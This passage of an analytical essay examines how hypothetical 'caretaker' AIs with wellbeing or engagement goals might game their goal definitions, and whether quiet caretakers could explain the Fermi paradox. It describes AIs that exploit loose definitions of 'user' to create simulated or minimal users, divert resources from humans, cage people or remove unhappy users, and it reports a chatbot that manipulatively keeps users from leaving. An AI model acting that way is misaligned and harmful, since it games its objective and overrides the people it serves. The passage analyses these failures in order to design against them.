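If robots could bring stored embryos to term and raise the children, a caretaker could start a new population without willing parents, even after the last user had died. A population of 10,000 that doubled every 30 years would reach ten billion in about 600 years. Nobody knows how well such children would fare. If their wellbeing were 0.6, they would still raise total wellbeing but lower the average for as long as happier people were alive.

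Simulated people would need much less energy. Suppose computers could run one on 20 watts, which is about what a human brain uses. The 10 kilowatts that support one human would then support 500 simulated people:

10,000 watts / 20 watts = 500

At a wellbeing of 0.9 each, they would add 450 to the total, while the human would add 0.9. Nobody has yet run a human mind on a computer, and it is uncertain whether such a mind would be conscious. But a caretaker's definition of a user might not require consciousness.

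Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into wellbeing much more efficiently than a human can. They expect that such beings could arise in several ways. Software needs no housing or transport and doesn't age, and its owner can copy it quickly. Engineers could also leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure. Artificial minds also wouldn't have to share our imbalance between pain and pleasure. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much.

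*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse the possibility that an individual might gain more from resources than any human could with the possibility that a large crowd might outweigh humans through numbers alone. For a caretaker, the difference depends on the goal. The total goal caps each person's wellbeing at 1, so no single being can outweigh two people with excellent lives, but a crowd can outweigh anyone. The average goal gives no credit for numbers as such, but adding 900 simulated people with a wellbeing of 1 to a hundred users averaging 0.9 would raise the average to 0.99 without improving any of the original lives.

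The cap on each person also affects what kind of mind the caretaker would build. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if a mind's capacity for welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, the greatest total welfare comes from huge numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few giant ones. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Under the total goal, even a giant mind can't score more than 1, so the caretaker would look for the smallest mind that scored close to 1.

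Such a mind might be very simple. If wellbeing means having one's preferences satisfied, designers could build a mind that wants only what is already true, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers exclude preferences they consider unreasonable, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could meet stricter requirements too, for example by giving a digital mind easily satisfied wants for friendship and achievement in virtual reality. The engagement goal may not require a mind at all, because a small program that never logs out could register 24 hours of use a day.

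The table compares what each method would achieve using one human's energy budget. It assumes a minimal system runs on a thousandth of a watt and simulated people use the entertainments for ten hours a day.

| New user | Power for each | Number on 10 kilowatts | Total goal, per day | Engagement goal, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, by birth or from an embryo | 10 kilowatts | 1 | 0.9 | 10 hours |
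| Simulated person | 20 watts | 500 | 450 | 5,000 hours |
| Minimal system | 0.001 watts | 10 million | Up to 10 million, if it counts as a user | 240 million hours |

Given these figures, a caretaker with the total goal would have reason to take supplies from the humans who are still alive. Diverting one person's supplies to simulated people would gain 450 points a day and lose 0.9. Shulman and Bostrom draw the same conclusion about simple utilitarianism, which would require us to give super-beneficiaries everything once they existed, and to let humanity perish if we were no longer useful.

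"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" recommends a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If a caretaker had 100 terawatts, the human share would be 10 gigawatts, enough for a million people. A population of a few thousand would hardly notice the loss of the rest. But an AI that maximised total welfare wouldn't offer humans even this share unless its makers wrote it into the goal, because 10 gigawatts could support 500 million simulated people.

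### When demand starts to grow again

A caretaker that can create users doesn't face the diminishing returns on energy that it would with a fixed or shrinking population, because every additional 20 watts supports another person at 0.9, however many people there already are.

Even the gigawatt that the caretaker needs for its own computers and factories would support 50 million simulated people. If it doubled its power supply every 50 years from that level, it would use the Sun's entire output after about 2,900 years, and other stars would be just as useful. Distant dangers would also matter again, because a growing population might still be there to face them.

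Capping the day's total at 90 would prevent this growth. The caretaker would replace users as they died and stop at 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 0.9. It might choose simulated replacements because they need less power, but it would gain nothing from a 101st person, except as insurance against losing one of the others.

### Definitions that let in too much

A caretaker AI with a clear goal has no reason to change what "user" means, because serving easier users would do nothing for the goal it has now. The danger is that the definition already covers things the AI's makers never thought of, or that training gave it a different idea of a user from the one they intended.

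In a well-known example from Yudkowsky, an AI is trained to value human happiness using examples of smiling people. Molecule-sized smiling faces might fit what it learned, and they would be much easier to produce in bulk than happy people, so the AI might fill space with them. It could know that the faces felt nothing and still make them, if its training had taught it to value the pattern of a smiling face.

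Yudkowsky and Soares give a more elaborate example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander's review of the book, archived under the title *mink*, describes four versions of what happens once Mink becomes superintelligent:

- With no complications, it puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day and express delight.
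- With a minor complication, it prefers synthetic conversation partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs that it has designed to be delighted.
- With a modest complication, strings of nonsense activate its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, and it has its synthetic partners send it nonsense for ever.
- With a big complication, it ends up preferring angry partners to happy ones.

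According to Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares think the first version is far too simple to happen, and expect a real AI to have many complications of different sizes. Still, an AI with the engagement goal would have reason to use the cages if the goal's definition covered only humans, because nobody can use the service for more than 24 hours a day. Companion chatbots already act out something similar. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes one that responds to a goodbye by pretending to grab the user's arm and refusing to let them go.

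The second version would apply to a caretaker if its definition of a user included synthetic partners, or if its training had led it to prefer them. In a civilisation that was already dying out, it wouldn't necessarily have to kill anyone. It could replace each user who died with a synthetic one, and the number of satisfied users in its records would stay the same.

*Book Review*, a largely sympathetic reader's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, explains why an AI is likely to prefer substitutes to humans. Training an AI for one result tends to produce several drives that together lead to that result during training, but may not afterward. Humans might satisfy some of those drives, but something else would probably satisfy them better. Even an AI that liked having people as pets could design something it liked more.

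In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that the book relies heavily on a comparison between AI training and natural selection. No engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or changed it when something went wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that developers would inevitably produce something like Mink. It is less reassuring about a caretaker that has run for centuries, whose users spend their days in simulated worlds and no longer check its goals.

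Yudkowsky and Soares describe subtler failures in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. An AI might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. It might put digitised human brains into a simulation and leave them alone, where whoever first mastered the environment would become a permanent dictator. Or it might keep humans but edit them to suit its other preferences. They offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

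A particular danger of the existing-users goal is that an AI that can't add users could still alter the ones it has so that they are content with very little. Whether they would still count as the same people depends on how the AI's makers defined identity.

Makers could try to avoid these failures by defining users indirectly, as whoever the makers would recognise as users if they fully understood the situation. Yudkowsky and Soares think people might one day be able to build an AI that reliably did what they meant, without giving it a complete list of human values. They regard this as a pipe dream with present methods, in which developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand their inner workings.

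### Reasons to have fewer users

The average goal gives a caretaker a reason to get rid of unhappy people. Ninety-nine users at 0.9 and one at 0.5 have an average of 0.896. Curing the unhappy user would raise the average to 0.9, but so would that user's death. If the best available treatment would bring the user only to 0.7, the average would be 0.898, so the death would give the higher score. The others' grief would outweigh this advantage only if it lowered each person's wellbeing by more than 0.002. In a simulated world, the caretaker might prevent this grief by impersonating the dead user.

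Happy users are not safe under this goal either. If a hundred people share 900 units equally, each has a wellbeing of 0.9, but one survivor with all 900 would have a wellbeing of 0.999.

Under the minimum-standard goal, the death of someone who can't reach the standard and would otherwise live another 40 years would raise the score by up to 14,600 points. The total goal normally protects unhappy people, because even a poor life adds to the score. But if its makers subtract a neutral level of 0.5 to avoid the repugnant conclusion, anyone below 0.5 lowers the score, and the caretaker has the same reason to remove them.

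The caretaker could also reduce the number of unhappy users without killing anyone. It might discourage births in families whose children were likely to struggle. If its definition of a user required regular contact with its services, it could push dissatisfied people to move away and then stop counting them.

One fix is to divide total wellbeing by a fixed number of people, counting the dead as zero. A death would then always lower the average. But if that number is the size of the founding population and only its members count, the result is the existing-users goal divided by a constant, which leaves out everyone born later.

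### Lists, consent and descent

A fixed list of users removes the AI's reward for creating new people, but it may not stop the AI from copying the people on the list. Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy of a digital mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. If each copy of a listed user also counted as a user, the AI could turn one user into a trillion.

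Running users faster would create a similar loophole. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and argue that we should measure the benefit of a longer life in the time a mind experiences. If a listed user moved into software and ran a thousand times faster, they would experience almost three years in each calendar day. If the goal counted experienced time, the caretaker would have a reason to gather energy for ever faster computers, even if no names were added to the list. The makers could prevent this by counting calendar days and allowing only one living instance of each person.

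Another safeguard is to require the present users' consent before the caretaker creates anyone. This works best when there are many independent people to ask. When only one user is left, that person could authorise a trillion newcomers on a whim. The caretaker would also have had centuries to influence its users' tastes and opinions, so their agreement might not mean much.

Newcomers could then outvote everyone else. If simulated people could vote, the energy that supports one human would support 500 voters, and the caretaker could design them to approve of further expansion. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to shape new minds to consent to an arrangement, and compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular attitudes. They also suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A caretaker's makers could go further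 and give newcomers no vote on whether to create more newcomers.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They suggest two further possible rules for doing so, a quota and a requirement that parents set aside enough money for each child in advance. A quota would restrain a caretaker because it limits n, the number of users. The savings requirement could backfire, because a caretaker that wanted more users would first have to stockpile resources for them.

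Defining users by human descent would exclude simulated strangers, smiling molecules and programs that never log out, but the caretaker could still raise embryos without limit. Each human needs 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much power as a simulated person, so the population would grow more slowly, but the total goal would still reward every added person. The definition would also need to specify which descendants count, because a dish of nerve cells grown from a user's skin has human ancestry, and so would a person whom the caretaker had engineered to be small, placid and easily pleased.

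Defining users by descent might also exclude beings who deserve care. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principles that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they differ in what they are made of or how they came into existence. If these principles are right, a user who moved into software would have as strong a claim to care as before, but a definition that required a biological body would end the caretaker's duty to them.

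Makers could combine a fixed list of users with a minimum standard for everyone else. The caretaker would receive full credit for the wellbeing of listed users and a penalty if anyone else fell below the standard, but no credit for raising others above it. This resembles the asymmetric views that Shulman and Bostrom describe, on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating bad lives but no comparable reason to create good ones. Children born to users would receive decent care, and the caretaker would gain nothing by creating more people.

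The AI would still have a reason to prevent births, because a child outside the list could lower its score but never directly raise it. Its makers could forbid it to harm anyone or to interfere with people's decisions about having children. The rule against interfering would be hard to enforce, because the AI could reduce births just by making its entertainment a little better.

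## Could inactive caretakers explain why no alien civilisations are seen?

The idea that pleasure keeps aliens at home is older than the published version of Hanson's Great Filter. Hanson circulated a draft in August 1996, and Bostrom (1996) replied in *Re: The great filter*, asking why any intelligent being would explore cold and monotonous space if it could live in a much richer virtual world, or get satisfaction from drugs and electrical stimulation. Bostrom separately listed the possibility that advanced life expands in ways we can't see.

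Caretaker AIs can explain why we see no alien civilisations only if nearly every civilisation able to build them withdraws into its pleasures and nearly every caretaker stays small.

### How rare the exceptions must be

Suppose N civilisations have built caretakers, all of them long enough ago and near enough to us that we would see any that expanded. If each stays quiet with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that we see none is:

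qᴺ

For even odds of an empty sky, q has to equal 0.5^(1/N).

| Civilisations | Chance that each stays quiet | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1 in 1,443 |
| 1 million | 0.9999993 | 1 in 1.44 million |

Civilisations that never withdraw also count as exceptions if they settle space. If 99 per cent withdraw and 99 per cent of their caretakers stay small, about 20 civilisations in 1,000 expand, and the chance of seeing none among those 1,000 is about 2 in a billion.

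A caretaker could also fail to stay small in several ways. Its goal might reward extra users without limit, it might gather equipment for tiny gains in wellbeing or certainty, or it might accidentally launch a self-copying probe once everyone is dead. If caretakers had an independent 99 per cent chance of avoiding each of these three failures, about 97 per cent would stay small. With more than about 23 civilisations, we would then be more likely than not to see at least one.

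The limit of 1 in 1,443 applies to the chance that a caretaker starts to expand at any point in its existence. A caretaker that switches itself off after a thousand years could therefore have at most a 7 in ten million chance of starting to expand in any year, while one that keeps running for a billion years could have at most a 7 in ten trillion chance. This makes the absence of visible alien civilisations much easier to explain if caretakers eventually shut down.

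### A small part of a very large filter

In a mailing-list exchange about an imagined machine that gives its wearer instant, safe pleasure, John Clark suggested that such machines might explain the Fermi paradox, because people who could rewrite their own emotions and goals might never want to change back. Hanson disagreed in *Re: Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?* (2 November 1998). He estimated that the whole filter preventing visible civilisations amounts to a factor of more than 10²⁰, and he doubted that the machines could explain "even a factor of 10". To do that, they would have to destroy civilisation completely on nine planets out of ten, so that nothing as advanced appeared there again for at least a billion years.

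The steps of the filter multiply, so their effects can be compared in powers of ten. Hanson's factor of 10 is one power out of twenty, and caretakers with one exception in 1,443 would account for just over three. The example with 1,000 civilisations therefore assumes that earlier steps, such as the origin of life, have already accounted for seventeen by reducing 10²⁰ starting places to 1,000 civilisations. Nobody can estimate those steps to within a factor of a thousand, and if they were a thousand times harder, there would be only one civilisation and caretakers would not be needed to explain why no others are seen.

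Caretakers that stop may also fail to meet Hanson's billion-year condition, because another intelligent species might evolve on the habitable planet they leave behind and build its own caretaker, creating another chance of expansion. A caretaker that kept running could prevent this, but it could itself go wrong at any time during those billion years.

Hanson had given a similar answer in August 1996 to a correspondent who thought new technology might make societies far more stable than any in history, and that some of them would suppress colonisation. Hanson replied that even if only one civilisation in a thousand escaped such suppression, an enormous filter would still need explaining.

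### People who refuse the pleasures

Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that widespread wireheading could explain the Fermi paradox, because natural selection favours people who resist it. They add that minds might evolve to rely less on reward and more on rules about what they ought to do, but leave open whether humanity would have enough time to adapt.

People who resist a caretaker's entertainments could become the majority fairly quickly. Suppose one person in a million resists in a population of ten billion, and these 10,000 people pass their resistance to all their children. If they double every 30 years while everyone else halves every 45.5 years, they become the majority after about 360 years, when each group numbers about 41 million. But like Miller's breeders, they would dwindle if too many of their children gave in. This might happen because a caretaker could redesign its entertainments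 for each child, while selection works only from one generation to the next.

Hanson argued that escaping selection would require global control over reproduction, through a strong world government that regulated childbearing, local economic growth and the spread of ideas. He considered this unlikely, but a caretaker AI would already have most of that control. The LessWrong post *The Fermi paradox implies domination* argues that a dominant AI could hold steady preferences and enforce them for very long periods, whereas it is hard to believe that biological populations would all restrain themselves. The main advantage of the caretaker explanation over Miller's Great Temptation is that a caretaker could stop every group that wanted to leave for other stars, while in a free society any of a thousand groups might decide to go.

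A caretaker would stop people from emigrating only if its goal gave it a reason. A caretaker with the total goal would help them leave, because emigrants who multiply raise its score. An engagement caretaker would want to keep people who might otherwise stop using its services, but it would also want more users, so it might still expand. The minimum-standard goal gives the strongest reason to keep people home, because a dangerous voyage could push somebody below the standard. Even that caretaker would stay small only if something limited how far it went to make certain that nobody fell below the standard.

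### Shared reasons to stay small

The arithmetic above assumes that each caretaker stays small or expands independently of the others, but they might share a reason to stay small. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared cause keeps every caretaker small, and that otherwise each one independently stays small with probability 0.9. The average caretaker then has a 95 per cent chance of staying small. If 1,000 caretakers were independent, each with that average chance, the probability that all stay small and we see none of them would be about 5 in 10²³. With the shared cause, it is 50 per cent.

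But the shared cause has to stop almost every caretaker from expanding. If each still had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the probability of seeing no alien civilisations would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 in 46,000.

Every civilisation faces the same distances between stars, delays in sending orders and danger that distant copies will turn against their maker. If these problems make expansion not worthwhile for almost any goal, nearly all caretakers might stay at home. But the same problems would probably keep other civilisations at home too. In that case, neither pleasure nor caretakers would be needed to explain why no alien civilisations are seen.

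Shared training methods are a less promising explanation. Developers around different stars can't copy one another, though similar problems might lead them to similar methods. For example, hours of use are easier to measure than wellbeing. If that led most developers to choose the engagement goal, their caretakers would share a reason to expand. Instrumental convergence is another shared cause that favours expansion.

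### The case for expecting AI to expand

In June 2026, the researcher Gavin Leech offered several scenarios in which AI could explain why no alien civilisations are seen, and Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson replied that such an AI would probably expand. They disagree about how often an AI would have a goal that left the rest of the universe alone. Sandberg's work with Armstrong gives one reason to think such goals would be rare, since launching probes might take so little energy that even a slight interest in distant matter would justify it.

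In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton disputes a 2024 article by Martin Rees and Mario Livio, which suggested that machine intelligence might not be expansionist because natural selection would not shape it. Walton replies that selection requires only variation, inheritance and some non-random process that favours certain variants. Machines that copied themselves across the galaxy would meet all three conditions. Since distant copies would become different from one another, an AI could avoid selection only by not expanding.

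This argument is about what happens after the first self-copying machine leaves, so it doesn't show that a caretaker would send one. But a single exception would matter a lot, because the machines that spread fastest would soon outnumber the rest. Walton also finds it contrived that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would then lose all interest in expansion. That objection doesn't apply to a caretaker, which kills nobody and whose users die out over many generations.

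James Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats a dangerous Great Filter and an unfriendly AI as risks that tend to exclude each other. If some later obstacle stops nearly every civilisation from spreading, few can be producing AIs that spread. His models therefore assume that humanity faces at most one of these risks. A caretaker that stayed small would be an exception, because the AI would itself be part of the obstacle.

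The absence of visible civilisations is only weak evidence for inactive caretakers. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 10 per cent chance to many civilisations with inactive caretakers, 30 per cent to many civilisations that expand visibly, and 60 per cent to hardly any civilisations. An empty sky rules out visible expansion. The chance of inactive caretakers then rises to 14 per cent and the chance of hardly any civilisations rises to 86 per cent, which is still six times as likely.

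A disputed principle called the self-indication assumption would change this. It favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. Grace uses it in *sia says ai is no big threat* to argue that the filter probably lies ahead of us, and hence that an AI explosion is unlikely. If the caretaker hypothesis implied 1,000 civilisations at our stage and the rarity hypothesis only one, the principle would multiply the odds of the caretaker hypothesis by 1,000 and raise its probability above 99 per cent. But it would equally favour the hypothesis that nuclear war, or anything else, stops civilisations after our stage. Grace also discusses a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, under which the probability of an AI explosion depends on whether AIs count as observers.

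### What astronomers could see

The lack of visible alien civilisations might mean that caretakers acquire only what care requires, or that they acquire more in ways nobody has noticed. Current searches can't distinguish between these possibilities for any civilisation of modest size.

The most general method is to look for waste heat. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, absorbs starlight and re-emits most of the energy as infrared radiation. The table compares levels of power use, with figures for the Earth, the Sun and a galaxy taken from *Starry Messages* (2010).

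| Activity | Power in watts | Could a search for waste heat find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker with its last few users | 10⁹ | No |
| Caretaker with ten billion users | 10¹⁴ | No |
| Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | No |
| Using 7 per cent of the Sun's output | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Possibly, if nearby and not confused with dust or a galaxy |
| Using 4 per cent of a large galaxy's starlight | 1.6 × 10³⁶ | Yes, in a galaxy with little dust or star formation |

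Even if each of a galaxy's hundred billion stars had a caretaker with ten billion users, the caretakers would together use 10²⁵ watts, a fortieth of the Sun's output. This falls short of the figure in the last row by a factor of about 160 billion.

Searches around individual stars are prone to false alarms. Project Hephaistos, a search for Dyson spheres, checked about five million stars and found a few small, cool ones with unexplained infrared light amounting to 7 to 17 per cent of their total output. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. The infrared came from distant galaxies that appeared about one arcsecond from each star, too close for the earlier telescope to separate. Dust around young stars can produce a similar signal, so the project's earlier limits on how many stars have Dyson spheres were weak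 except for spheres that block most of a star's light.

Searches of whole galaxies test for expansion on a much larger scale. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found no resolved galaxy in its search area where alien technology was reprocessing more than 85 per cent of the starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) set upper limits of about 2 to 3 per cent from some 20,000 galaxies. These limits are based on a typical galaxy's brightness, and the method excluded galaxies whose colours resembled those of starbursts or active black holes, so it might have removed a galaxy that does contain such technology.

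The most careful measurement is by Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, then tested whether adding Dyson spheres explained the galaxy's light better. Dust glows in the infrared, as the spheres' waste heat would, but it also reddens the visible light from a galaxy's gas. When the researchers added artificial signals to the data to test the method, they could detect spheres that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation.

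None of the 129 galaxies showed a swarm, so Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. This limit can tighten the earlier arithmetic. If every galaxy had produced 1,000 caretakers, and any that expanded had gone on to capture that much light, then no more than about 1 in 38,000 caretakers could have expanded.

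An AI could still gather many resources without appearing in these searches. It could store matter and use little energy, or send out small probes like Ivliev's. The limits from Curtis and colleagues apply to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, so colder ones might have gone undetected. Hanson noted that small alien colonies could be hard to find even in the Solar System, although we would have noticed if aliens had rebuilt most of the asteroid belt.

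A caretaker that grew steadily would not stay hidden for long. If it started with 100 terawatts and doubled its power use every 50 years, it would be using the equivalent of 7 per cent of the Sun's output after about 1,900 years. To remain unseen for millions of years, it would have to stop growing or leave almost everything it gathered unused.

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) proposes combining radio, optical and spectroscopic searches to help establish whether technological beings are rare or hiding. Searches for simple life are also relevant. If life turned out to have started independently on many planets, that early step would be easier than it might have been, and more of the filter would have to come from later obstacles, including caretakers.
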